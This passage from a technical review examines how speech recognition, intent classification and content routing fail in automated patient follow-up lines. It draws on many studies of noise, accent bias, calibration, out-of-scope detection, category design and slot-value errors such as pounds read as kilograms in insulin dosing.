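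Ellis and colleagues also built an automated judge by refining an LLM's instructions on part of the data. On 50 test utterances, it matched the settled ratings 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%). The two doctors' original ratings matched 94% and 80% of the time, but the doctors had helped settle the final ratings. Fifty cases are too few to show how often the judge would miss a rare, dangerous error. The judge's instructions list "two days" becoming "two weeks" as an example of minor impact, which would be wrong for a patient who has just lost part of their vision.

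The judge needs a correct transcript for comparison, so it can't protect a caller during a live call. It can help a service audit recorded calls after people have transcribed them correctly.

### Small increases in noise

Jiang and colleagues measured how noise affects the steps after transcription. They added office, cafeteria and traffic sounds at three volumes to 272 consultations in which actors played the patients. Whisper transcribed each version, and an LLM with fixed settings turned each transcript into a note and one of three triage labels for urgency. Since nothing else changed, any difference between versions came from the noise.

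| Audio | WER | Unsafe notes | Triage label same as with clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 13.60% | – |
| Quiet noise (15 dB) | 17.25% | 27.21% | 93.01% |
| Medium noise (10 dB) | 18.02% | 25.74% | 92.65% |
| Loud noise (5 dB) | 20.63% | 40.44% | 91.54% |

At 15 dB, the speech is about 32 times as powerful as the noise. Noise at this level raised the WER by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the number of unsafe notes, from 37 to 74 of the 272. Another LLM, GPT-5.2, classified notes as unsafe by comparing them with facts that doctors had checked, so the doubling depends partly on that model's classifications. The slight dip at medium noise suggests that the results depend heavily on which words the noise happens to cover.

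The notes are generated text, while the triage label is closer to what a fixed-output system produces. The label was far more stable than the notes, and quiet noise changed it in only 19 consultations. Many errors that spoil a note don't affect a choice among three triage levels. They would matter more when choosing from a library of 40 messages, where smaller differences in meaning lead to different replies.

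A stable triage label can also be wrong. The last column compares each label with the one from clean audio, so a patient wrongly judged non-urgent both times counts as a match. Background speech at 15 dB made 66.91% of the notes unsafe, while 91.91% of the labels stayed the same.

### Speakers whom the average hides

Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% for 95 callers in 100 and 40% for the other five. If everyone says the same amount, the average is 6.75%. If the five say half as much as the others, it falls to 5.9%, because each caller is weighted by the number of words they say. Either average would seem acceptable in a report, yet on a line that handles 100,000 calls a year, it would hide 5,000 calls in which two words in five are wrong.

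*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) points out that clinicians tend to speak in long, orderly statements during consultations, while patients give shorter, quieter and less certain replies. A WER for the whole conversation therefore mostly measures how well the recogniser handles the doctor, and can likewise hide errors in the patient's speech.

Differences in error rates by accent and ethnicity are well documented. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial recognisers on speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The mean WER was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The product mattered as much as the group. On ChicanX speakers, Amazon's recogniser had a WER of 13% and IBM's had 35%. *Evaluating Bias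 in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) also found its most robust differences by accent and ethnicity, and little difference between speakers from six US regions.

The evidence on age is harder to interpret. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) reports that recognisers do worse with children, whose voices vary more. Among adults, an unbalanced test group can create a false pattern. In one dataset, people aged 31 to 45 had the highest word error rate of any age group, which *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) attributes to poor balancing of speakers rather than to age.

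Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, ran Whisper on speech from 83 older adults reading commands to a voice assistant. The word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, but no higher for people with mild impairment. A larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap. Loudness, voice quality and the proportion of silence predicted errors. The gap may be larger on a telephone line, because these speakers only read short sentences and the team excluded people with severe impairment.

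Speech disorders can reduce accuracy much more. Dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow, can reduce it to 50–60%, according to earlier studies that *Voice-Controlled Scratch* cites. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) describes how stuttering leads to truncated and misread utterances. A diagnosis or speech habit only imperfectly predicts recognition accuracy for one person. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) compared 13 speakers and found no consistent link between broken or repeated words and poor recognition, though the two speakers with the most recognition errors produced many such words.

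To compare languages, Zolkepli counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, since some scripts put no spaces between words. Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 7.5% on the typical language of the 58 tested, but the mean was 30.5% because the model did very badly on some of them. A Malay version of the model had the same word error rate on English, 3.5%, but was unusable on most other languages, so a test on English alone would have shown no difference between the two.

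These gaps matter for safety because illness and distress change how people speak. A frail patient may talk quietly and stop often, and *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* lists emotional speech among the conditions that raise error rates. The recogniser may therefore make the most errors with the callers who most need the right reply. A service can look for these callers without knowing anyone's accent or diagnosis by calculating the WER for each caller and examining the worst tenth.

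### Catching errors before they matter

The simplest remedy is a fallback rule that asks the user again when confidence is low, but recognisers can be overconfident too. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), wrongly recognised words had a typical confidence score of 0.87 in one recogniser and 0.70 in another. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that noise causes some errors with high confidence scores, and *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that Whisper assigns high confidence to text it hallucinates from non-speech audio.

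*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) measured how many errors better scoring could find in meetings recorded by distant microphones. It looked for errors that a clearer repetition would fix. When 70% of flags had to be correct, a standard uncertainty measure found 4.0% of these errors and the paper's own trained scorer found 32.5%. When only half had to be correct, the figures rose to 23.8% and 61.7%. Telephone audio is usually cleaner, but designers still have to choose between missing errors and asking callers to repeat themselves unnecessarily.

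A recogniser can also keep several candidate transcripts. If one contains "is" and another "isn't", the line can repeat the question about bleeding instead of accepting the first candidate. This helps only when the correct words are among the candidates, and often they are not. Parashar and colleagues found that always choosing the best of five candidates would remove only 27–28% of word errors. Using an LLM to infer the correct text from the five removed 5–6%.

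Asking speakers to repeat the doubtful words worked better, removing 16–23% of the errors in meetings. However, the team simulated the replies with clearer recordings or synthetic speech. Real callers might rephrase, lose patience or hang up, and those with unfamiliar accents would probably be asked to repeat themselves more often.

Reading an answer back lets the patient check its meaning directly, even when the recogniser gives it a high confidence score. The read-back can be an approved message, such as "You told me there is no extra bleeding. Is that right?" Suppose the recogniser reverses the meaning of 2% of answers, patients object to 80% of the wrong read-backs, and the recogniser correctly interprets 95% of those objections. The system then corrects 76% of the reversals, which reduces wrong answers from 2,000 to 480 per 100,000 calls.

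These invented figures are probably optimistic, because a recogniser that has misheard a caller once is more likely to mishear them again. Patients may also agree out of politeness or confusion. In the freight calls, the agent's log contained a full request for confirmation followed by "Ok", although the caller had spoken before hearing the question. A line should accept a confirmation only after it has finished playing the read-back.

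For a few critical questions, the line can ask patients to press a key instead of speaking, as in "Press 1 if you have any bleeding, or 2 if you have none." Each key sends its own pair of tones, which ordinary software can identify without a learned component, so noise, accent and slurred speech have little effect on the answer. Patients can still press the wrong key, especially if they have a tremor or have just had eye surgery, so the line should read this answer back too. It should also let patients speak to a person if they cannot use the keypad.

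Keypads and read-backs guard against recognition errors only in answers to questions the designers included. If a patient mentions chest pain during a call about an eye and the recogniser misses the words, the phone system will not read them back or ask the patient to confirm them with a keypress.

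## Inputs put in the wrong category

A perfect transcript can still lead to the wrong message. The intent classifier must assign whatever the patient said to a label from a closed list that people wrote in advance. Patients have never seen the list, and some of what they say fits none of the labels.

### How a classifier picks from a closed list

Suppose a cut-down version of the surgical follow-up line has four intents. For each utterance, the model calculates a raw score z for every intent, which is higher the more the utterance resembles that intent's training examples. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

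p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3) + e^(z_4))

A patient says, "My calf has swollen up since I got home." This can be a sign of a blood clot, which needs urgent care, but none of the four intents covers it. Many of the training examples for "asks about the dressing" mention swelling, so that intent gets the highest score.

| Intent | Raw score z | e^z | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the dressing | 1 | 2.718 | 0.95 |
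| Reports pain | −3 | 0.050 | 0.02 |
| Reports bleeding | −3 | 0.050 | 0.02 |
| Has no problems | −3 | 0.050 | 0.02 |

The line takes the largest share as its confidence score and plays a message about changing dressings, with a confidence of 0.95.

Softmax only compares the intents' raw scores with one another. Adding 8 to every raw score leaves the shares unchanged, so a clear question about the dressing, with raw scores of 9, 5, 5 and 5, would also get 0.95. The calf message's low raw scores were a hint that it resembled nothing in the training data, but softmax discards this information. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, points out that softmax has no "none of the above" option and that neural networks can give very high scores to nonsense.

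Designers can add a "none of these" label to the list, but it helps only when the system chooses it over all the other labels.

### Four kinds of error

These invented examples come from the same line. They don't cover utterances that contain several requests, or wrongly extracted details, which cause trouble even when the system identifies the right intent.

| Error | Patient says | What the line does |
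|---|---|---|
| Confusion between similar intents | "The dressing's soaked through" | Explains how to change a dressing, though the patient is bleeding |
| Out-of-scope input accepted | "Can my son park outside?" | Plays a message about wound care |
| In-scope input rejected | "It's giving me gyp" (it hurts) | Asks the patient to repeat, then asks again |
| Category never created | "My calf has swollen up" | Plays a wrong message or, at best, apologises |

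Rejecting an in-scope input usually does the least harm, as long as the fallback leads to a person. If it leads only to another "Sorry, I didn't catch that", the patient may hang up without reporting the pain.

A missing category is the hardest of these errors to find by testing. People who label test data using the designers' list of categories will mark the calf message as out of scope. The test will then count a classifier's rejection of the message as correct, even though the patient may have a clot and gets no useful reply. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to read the rejected messages and identify the missing categories.

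Confusion between similar intents often comes from the list of intents too. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) had 41 freely downloadable language models sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 intents. For 21 of the models, the most common error was labelling a request to play music as a question about music. Because the models came from many developers, the researchers attribute this error to overlapping labels. Clearer labels might fix this kind of overlap, while a better model may not.

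Health messages show the same pattern. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes using GPT-4o-mini to sort real messages into twelve health intents. Almost all the model's disagreements with human annotators were between neighbouring intents, such as when it chose general health information and the annotator chose something more specific. These errors matter little in a survey of what people ask. They matter more on a follow-up line, where mistaking "spreading redness" for the neighbouring category "mild redness" could lead the system to reassure a patient it should send to the eye clinic.

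### What a score of 0.95 is worth

If the classifier is calibrated, about 95 in 100 of the answers it scores at 0.95 are right. Calibration describes a group of answers, so it cannot show whether the calf message is one of the other five. It also holds only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose that 1,000 in-scope test utterances score about 0.95 and 950 of the labels are right. In live use, patients add 100 out-of-scope utterances that also score 0.95, and all of those labels are wrong. Now 950 out of 1,100 labels are right, or 86%, even though the model has not changed.

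Engineers often summarise calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by score, measure the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. This average can hide larger errors in the part of the range that matters. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three "decision models", which take a list of choices and return a probability for each instead of writing text. On yes-or-no questions about single choices, the calibration error was 3 to 9 percentage points. But roughly half to three quarters of the answers had scores below 0.1, where the models were mostly right and the answers were easy to get right. Without that bin, the error rose to 8 to 18 points.

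The line's fallback rule rejects any utterance that scores below a threshold, T. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to mark utterances as out of scope. With T at 0.6, the line accepts the wrong label for the calf message. With T at 0.96, it rejects the message, but it also rejects every real question about dressings with the same score, 0.95, because no threshold can separate utterances with equal scores.

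Designers seldom have a good collection of out-of-scope utterances, so they often set T from in-scope data alone, for example at the value that accepts 95% of in-scope test utterances. This fixes the rate of needless rejections at about 5% for similar callers but leaves the rate of wrong acceptances unknown. Rashwan and colleagues call the largest softmax share a brittle signal when used by itself, so they also train their classifier on artificial out-of-scope examples. They make some by blending the numerical representations of two intents and take others from a public set of general questions.

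### A symptom checker that asked the wrong questions

Aftab built a small text chatbot to see how such errors spread through a system. It offered to check three symptoms: abdominal pain, flashing lights in the eyes, and floaters. Aftab wrote the classifier's training examples, only 15 to 20 per intent, and mostly hand-written rules chose the next question.

The chatbot had users pick a symptom from a numbered menu. When a test user typed "1" for abdominal pain, the classifier labeled the input as flashing lights with a confidence of 0.51, so the chatbot asked about the user's eyes. This error was avoidable, since a line of ordinary code can read a menu number.

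Another test user was "worried about some eye discomfort", which the chatbot had no category for. The classifier labelled it as mild pain, and the dialogue step then started the questions about flashing lights. In Aftab's reconstruction of the conversation, the user answers "No" and the chatbot accurately records that there are no flashing lights, but the record doesn't include the discomfort.

A third user, who had finished the questions about abdominal pain, typed "Now I want to check flashing lights." The classifier mislabeled the request as an answer, and the chatbot recorded, without asking, that the user had flashing lights.

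Most of the classifier's labels were right when Aftab tested it on separate, labelled utterances. The error rate was much higher in tests of whole conversations, where one wrong label could start the wrong set of questions. A confidence threshold would not have solved this problem, because many right labels scored below 0.7 and several wrong ones scored above 0.5.

A prototype with so little training data can show that these failures are possible, but not how common they would be in a finished product. Aftab also interviewed one industry expert, for about 25 minutes, and the expert considered a missed symptom worse than a falsely recorded one. The thesis recommends buttons for the main choice, a confirmation question after an ambiguous message, a fallback for unrecognised input, and a better measure of uncertainty than the raw confidence score.

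### Running the model a hundred times

Aftab tried to supply that measure in the second agent with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network, normally only during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Aftab kept it on after training and ran each utterance through the network 100 times, randomly switching off 70% of the units in the affected layers on each pass.

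Each pass gives its own softmax shares. The agent averages them for each intent and calculates the entropy H of the averages, a measure of how widely they are spread:

p̄_i = (p_i from pass 1 + … + p_i from pass 100) / 100

H = −(p̄_1 log p̄_1 + p̄_2 log p̄_2 + … )

A simplified case with three intents and three passes shows why this can catch an error that can't be seen from a single score. Suppose every pass gives 0.95 to one intent and 0.025 to each of the others, so each pass looks equally confident whether or not the passes agree. If the top intent is the same in all three passes, the averages are also 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, and the entropy is 0.23 with natural logarithms. If the top intent is different in each pass, the averages are all 0.33 and the entropy is 1.10, the highest possible for three intents.

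The high dropout rate is meant to make the reduced networks give different answers for an unfamiliar utterance. A familiar utterance should still contain enough clues for the remaining 30% of units to reach the same answer each time.

Aftab trained the model on 5,661 short descriptions of symptoms in 25 categories and tested it on 1,000 more. It labelled 99.4% of them correctly, with a mean entropy of 0.098. For 1,000 unfamiliar inputs from a public set of out-of-scope requests, the mean entropy was 2.025, about 20 times as high.

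| Utterance | Label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "i can hardly breathe" | Hard to breathe | 0.071 |
| "i have internal pain … with a cold" | Internal pain | 0.327 |
| "am i connected to wifi" | Feeling cold | 1.057 |
| "what is the warranty on my microwave" | Skin issue | 2.302 |

In Aftab's design, a safety monitor sits between the classifier and the dialogue step. When the entropy is above a threshold, the monitor discards the label and either prompts the user to rephrase or hands over to a clinician.

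The test was easy because the unfamiliar inputs, such as questions about wifi and casinos, share almost no vocabulary with descriptions of symptoms. A message about a swollen calf would use many of the same words as those descriptions, so all 100 passes might give it the same wrong label and produce a low entropy. The gap between the two averages also doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs would fall below a given threshold. Before using the method, a clinic would need to test it on medical complaints left out of the training categories. It would also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents an LLM over the internet usually lacks.

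### Out-of-scope detection with language models

Researchers have known for years that closed-list classifiers reject too few of the inputs that fit none of their categories. In 2019, Larson and colleagues published CLINC150, a standard test of the problem with 150 intents and a separate set of out-of-scope requests. LLMs seemed to offer a solution, because their training covers many subjects that the designers never listed and they can follow an instruction to reject what doesn't fit.

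Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, concluded that LLMs get worse at detecting out-of-scope input as the number of intents grows, in line with earlier work. They tested three LLMs on dialogue from television shows (30 intents) and on conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot (8 intents). For each doubtful utterance, they had a small fine-tuned model pick out the most likely intents and gave the LLM only those. On the hospital data, this raised the out-of-scope F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for all three LLMs. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 33 to 45 out of 100, and Mixtral's from 13 to 41.

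Their other results fit the conclusion less well. Shortening the longer list made little difference to DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3 on the television data. When used alone with the full list, none of the three LLMs did clearly better with 8 intents than with 30, and Mixtral did much worse. The two datasets differ in subject, size and difficulty as well as number of intents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of list length.

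*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) also argues that a classifier which treats "out of scope" as one more class rejects inputs less accurately as the number of classes grows. It proposes first deciding whether an utterance lies near any known group of examples, and only then choosing an intent. But accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of intents. The models that Ganesh and colleagues tested averaged 47% accuracy on CLINC150's 150 intents and only 36% on 20 intents from a health supplement shop's real chat messages.

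*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a commercial system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small classifier classifies easy utterances. When an utterance looks unlike the training data, an LLM receives the classifier's three most likely intents and either picks one or rejects them all.

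The team taught the LLM to reject out-of-scope utterances without collecting any examples of them. Each training utterance appeared twice, once with its correct intent among the candidates and once with only wrong candidates, where the right answer was "out of scope". In a test where the LLM decided every case, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half the utterances the LLM rejected were in scope.

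Designers can always catch more out-of-scope inputs by rejecting more inputs overall. Zaera and colleagues compared their method with a rival one on messages to an online gaming company. The rival method caught 95% of out-of-scope inputs but labelled only 41% of in-scope ones correctly, while theirs caught 75% and labelled 56% correctly.

Newer models do better on long lists. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested two models on CLINC150. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the list of labels as guidance, and they trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, on the task.

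| | RoBERTa, trained on the task | Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope inputs rejected | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| In-scope inputs labelled correctly | 96.0% | 89.2% |

Even with 150 intents, the LLM wrongly accepted only 144 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests, while RoBERTa accepted 419. But the LLM made 486 errors on the 4,500 in-scope requests, while RoBERTa made 180. Judging by the published scores, about 160 of the LLM's 486 errors were needless rejections and the rest were wrong intents. At these rates, the LLM makes fewer errors in total only if more than about one request in five is out of scope. A health line might still prefer the LLM if accepting an out-of-scope complaint does more harm than confusing two routine questions. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so the LLM's training data may have included parts of it.

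A model that uses a rejection label well may still choose a wrong answer when the list has no such label. Munot tested the decision models Jev and Liquid d1 on lists in which every choice was wrong. They picked an answer every time, with a mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the data. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found a similar tendency in models that answer questions about videos. Removing the correct answer barely lowered their confidence in the answer they chose. Models may also fail to choose a rejection label when it is on the list. In one test in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right only 3.2% of the time when the correct choice was "None of the Above".

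The scores can also depend on the order of the list. Munot gave each decision model five identical copies of a correct choice, so each copy should have received a probability of 0.2. Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76–98% of their answers, and the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities was 37 to 79 percentage points. Jev's average gap was 17 to 26 points. OpenAI recommends thresholds on these probabilities for routing and review. A team that uses such thresholds should shuffle the list during testing, because moving an intent within the list could push its score across the threshold.

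A model's ability to tell cases apart is separate from its willingness to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured both in AI agents, using tasks that the agents should either carry out or leave alone. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the measure of discrimination, d′, rose from 1.37 to 1.78, but the model also became more willing to act. Under the standard formulas for these measures, GPT-5.5 would hold back on about 66% of the tasks it should leave alone, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4, and on 9% of the tasks it should carry out, compared with 21%. A service that replaces its classifier with a newer model should therefore measure rejections again, even if the new model is better overall.

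### The choice of categories

A classifier can only put patients in categories that exist, so whoever writes the list decides which differences between patients the system can respond to. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes TACOS, a list of 21 classes for messages to clinical chatbots. The list was designed for chatbots that generate their replies, where the class determines whether to block a message and which outside information to fetch, but it raises the same questions for a system with fixed replies.

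TACOS first divides messages into unsafe and safe, then into clinical and non-clinical. Nine classes are unsafe, including self-harm, high medical risk and attempts to extract the chatbot's instructions. The other twelve include irrelevant requests, appeals for empathy, descriptions of symptoms and eight kinds of question. These examples are from the paper:

| Message | Class | Group |
|---|---|---|
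| "I have an extreme fever and stomach hurts. Is this COPD?" | High medical risk | Unsafe |
| "I have hives appearing on my arms and legs." | Redirective or symptomatic | Safe |
| "Is it okay if I increase my diabetes medication dosage on my own?" | High medical risk | Unsafe |
| "Can I take inflammatory painkiller?" | Patient inquiry | Safe |

"Unsafe" here describes the risk of replying, not the state of the patient. The message about fever is unsafe because a chatbot might offer a bad diagnosis. Without its final question, the message would look like a description of symptoms and could count as safe. Hives are usually harmless but can be the start of a severe allergic reaction, and TACOS has no separate class for medical emergencies. That omission makes sense for a list meant to control what a model writes, but a follow-up line that used the list and sent all "safe" messages to routine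 replies could miss an emergency even if its classifier never made a mistake.

Lists of input categories can be too coarse or too fine. Seo and colleagues criticise a general safety benchmark that puts legal, medical and financial advice in one class. They also contrast "What is metformin?", which a drug database can answer, with a question about taking metformin in pregnancy, which depends on the patient's history. A system that put both questions under "asks about metformin" would have to give both the same message.

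Splitting classes makes classification harder. With about 1,600 training examples in total, one small model, Ko-BERT, was 79% accurate on the eight kinds of question and 57% accurate on all 21 classes. With 4,200 examples, its accuracy on the 21 classes was 73%.

The team also compared a single class for toxic messages with nine subtypes, such as insults aimed at particular groups. Merging the subtypes raised the overall accuracy of all five models they trained, from 84% to 88% for Klue-BERT. But the share of toxic messages that Klue-BERT caught fell from 98% to 93%. The version with nine subtypes also trained on nine times as many toxic examples, so the experiment can't show how much of either change came from the number of classes.

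Designers of a fixed-output system can merge two input categories if patients in both should always get the same message and the same action. If the right response differs, the categories need to stay separate, even if this lowers accuracy somewhat. For example, "wound is wet from the shower" and "wound is leaking" are similar in wording but need separate categories, because only the leaking wound requires a nurse.

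People may also disagree about where the boundaries between categories lie. Seo and colleagues' annotators classified a question about survival after liver cancer surgery as needing specialist sources, but the models often classified it as a general question. Most such errors occurred on messages that the annotators had taken a long time to settle. A high error rate between two classes may therefore mean that the definitions are unclear, and in that case more training data with the same definitions would reproduce the confusion. The experiments used only Korean text, and the team has not yet studied how these errors affect real clinical work.

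Designers also decide how much each error should count in training. The classifier in *ECHO* (2026), a proposed health assistant, gives missed unsafe messages a weight of 15 and the self-harm category a weight of 10. Such weights push the model to miss less, but also to raise more false alarms. They are judgements about harm, so clinicians should review them along with the messages.

Adding a missing category is easier with an LLM than with a classifier trained on a fixed list. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 intents and then tested it on 75 new ones. It scored 0% because it had no way to output the new labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the new list in its instructions, scored 93.9%. On the follow-up line, designers could add "reports leg swelling" to an LLM's list in a minute, while a model like RoBERTa would need new examples and retraining. Either way, the classifier may start putting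 utterances that used to go elsewhere, such as complaints of swelling around the wound, in the new category, so the team has to retest the old categories too.

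## Wrong content after the input has been classified

An utterance in the right category can still get the wrong reply, because content routing depends on more than the intent. It is a function R of three inputs:

R(intent, slot values, conversation history) = (message, action)

Even when people write R as ordinary rules, learned components supply the intent and often the slot values, and the history mostly records those components' outputs from earlier in the call. R can also be out of date, and an action can fail after R has correctly chosen it. The intent is correct in all of these invented examples from the surgical follow-up line.

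| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong slot value | Patient says "38 yesterday, 39.5 today" and the line stores a temperature of 38 |
| Second request ignored | "When can I drive? And the wound's bleeding" gets only the advice on driving |
| Outdated message | The line gives the telephone number of a ward that has moved |
| Message for another group | The line recommends ibuprofen to a pregnant patient |
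| Required notice skipped | Caller talks over the greeting and never hears that the line records calls |
| Fallback that loops | "Sorry, I didn't catch that" plays five times |
| Hand-off nobody receives | The call-back request goes to a nurse who is on leave |

### A correct formula with the wrong weight

Aftab works through an example of a wrong slot value in a third prototype, a text chatbot that calculates insulin doses for gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. The chatbot asks for the patient's weight and trimester, and a learned model extracts both from the answers. A hand-written rule then calculates the total daily dose by multiplying the weight in kilograms by 0.7 in the first trimester, 0.8 in the second or 0.9 in the third.

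Suppose a patient in the second trimester weighs 154 pounds, or 69.9 kilograms, and the chatbot takes 154 as kilograms.

Correct dose: 69.9 × 0.8 = 56 units

Dose given: 154 × 0.8 = 123 units

Every line of the calculation is correct, but the patient is told to take 2.2 times the right dose, which could cause a fatal drop in blood sugar. Aftab rated this error "catastrophic", the highest severity level. Other slot errors were rated "major", the next level down. For example, reading 70 kilograms as 7 would cut the dose from 56 units to 5.6.

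Aftab found these errors on paper by asking, for each message in the dialogue, what would happen if it were missing, too small, too large or of the wrong kind. This method can reveal an error before any patient encounters it, but not how often it would occur. The error can recur for every patient who answers in pounds, whereas a nurse doing the same calculation might question the weight.

The chatbot's reply is a template with a calculated value, so nobody has approved the dose of 123 units. The thesis recommends two safeguards in the dialogue. Asking for "your weight in kilograms" prevents many unit errors, although some patients will still answer in pounds. Reading the value back before calculating lets the patient catch a 70 that has become a 7. But reading back "154" without a unit would not reveal that the patient answered in pounds, because 154 is what they typed. Reading back "154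 kilograms, which is about 340 pounds" would give the patient a much better chance of noticing.

The software can also reject implausible values. This would stop a weight of 7 kilograms but not one of 154, which is unusual but possible. Comparing the answer with the weight in the patient's medical record would catch more errors. Aftab's safety argument leaves one goal open because the prototype cannot detect a wrong value that the model extracts with high confidence and that falls within the plausible range.

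### Asking users whether the system understood

A system can also read back its understanding of a whole problem. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Woebot did this. In October 2023, the team recruited 160 US adults and randomly assigned them to two weeks with either a rules-based Woebot or one that used LLMs to generate text. If a user felt low, the chatbot asked about the problem, classified it and checked its understanding with the user before choosing an exercise.

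Users confirmed that the rules-based version had understood their problem in 178 of 258 cases (69%), compared with 286 of 292 (98%) for the generative version. Users in the two groups were similarly satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot.

The percentages measure how often users agreed with the chatbot's account of their problem, but not whether the exercise that followed was suitable. Each case is a problem that a user described, so one person could be counted several times. The published example of a success ends with the user replying "pretty much". Users may also agree more readily with a fluent paraphrase of their own words than with the name of a category, even when both would lead to the same exercise.

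The result still weakens the claim that fixed replies are safer, because the version that used them failed to get the user's agreement in 80 cases, compared with 6 for the version that generated its replies. Campellone and colleagues also reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The worst reply they reported suggested to a "hungover" user that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Neither group had a serious adverse event.

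The trial was too small to compare rare harms, was not sized for a statistical comparison of the groups, and excluded people with a suicidal plan or intent. Even with no failures in 2,207 replies, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 700. Woebot Health paid for the study and employed its authors.

The models are also old. Most of the generative version ran on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022. A stronger model might now generate better replies, but it could also classify problems for a system with fixed replies. The trial did not test fixed replies with a stronger classifier. It compared a system using older rules and prewritten text with one using an LLM and generated text, so the gap of 29 percentage points could come from better understanding, better wording or both. The result is stronger evidence against the old way of interpreting users than against fixed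 replies.

The confirmation step was itself a barrier because it gave users a chance to object. A rules-based system without this step would have gone straight to an exercise in those 80 cases.

### Two requests in one utterance

A user who describes two problems can truthfully confirm that the system understood one, even though it ignored the other. Many classifiers assign only one intent per utterance. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025) explains that they usually encode the whole utterance as a single numerical representation, which makes simultaneous requests hard to separate.

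Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, measured how much worse a system performs when it allows only one intent per question. Their system answers questions about Korean health checkups. An LLM chooses from 29 intents, and a fixed table maps each intent to an agent, which is an LLM with instructions for one task, such as looking up a blood test. The agents generate their answers, but a fixed-output system could use the same kind of table to choose messages.

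The team wrote 120 questions that each combined two to four requests and together needed 277 agent runs. Limited to one intent per question, the system made 33% of the necessary runs. It could not have exceeded 43%, since it made only 120 runs. When it could assign several intents, it made 99% of the necessary runs and chose exactly the right set of agents for 113 of the 120 questions.

Serious errors were almost as common in the version with several intents as in the version with one. An LLM judge found at least one critical failure in 13.3% of answers from the version with several intents and 15.0% from the version with one. The version with several intents invented fewer numbers (2 instances against 6) but more often misjudged whether a result was normal (7 against 3). A fixed-output system that made the same misjudgment could send the approved message for a normal result when the result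 was abnormal.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "deterministic execution begins only after classification", so the table cannot correct a wrong intent. The table can also drop a request that the LLM has correctly identified, because hospital search and the three kinds of refusal take precedence and run alone. Someone who asks for a nearby hospital and also asks whether a blood pressure of 190 over 120 is dangerous would get only the hospital search. The 120 test questions included none of these four intents, so the 99% does not account for requests dropped this way.

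A classifier can also handle familiar pairs of requests but fail on new combinations. In *Known Intents, New Combinations*, Nandy (2026) trained small models on ten voice-assistant intents, using single requests and 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Two models that read the whole utterance at once identified every familiar pair correctly. Both scored 0% on utterances with three requests, because their training included none. A model that split utterances into clauses and classified each one scored 91.1%.

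Splitting requests into clauses helped little when the wording was new. The clause model got only 49.8% of pairs right, and perfect splits made no difference, so the errors came from classifying the clauses. Nandy generated these utterances from templates, and real patients' requests are less tidy. A service that tests its line only on common pairs of complaints could miss both problems.

Once the system has identified two requests, its designers must have decided which it handles first. Aftab's thesis describes an insulin user who gives their weight and adds that they feel tired, which could disrupt the dialogue. It recommends finishing the dose calculation and ignoring or "parking" the extra remark. Ignoring it would be dangerous if the patient wrote "70 kilos, and I'm shaky and sweating", because those can be signs of low blood sugar and the chatbot is about to recommend insulin. It would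 be safer to respond to urgent remarks at once and return to the others before the conversation ends.

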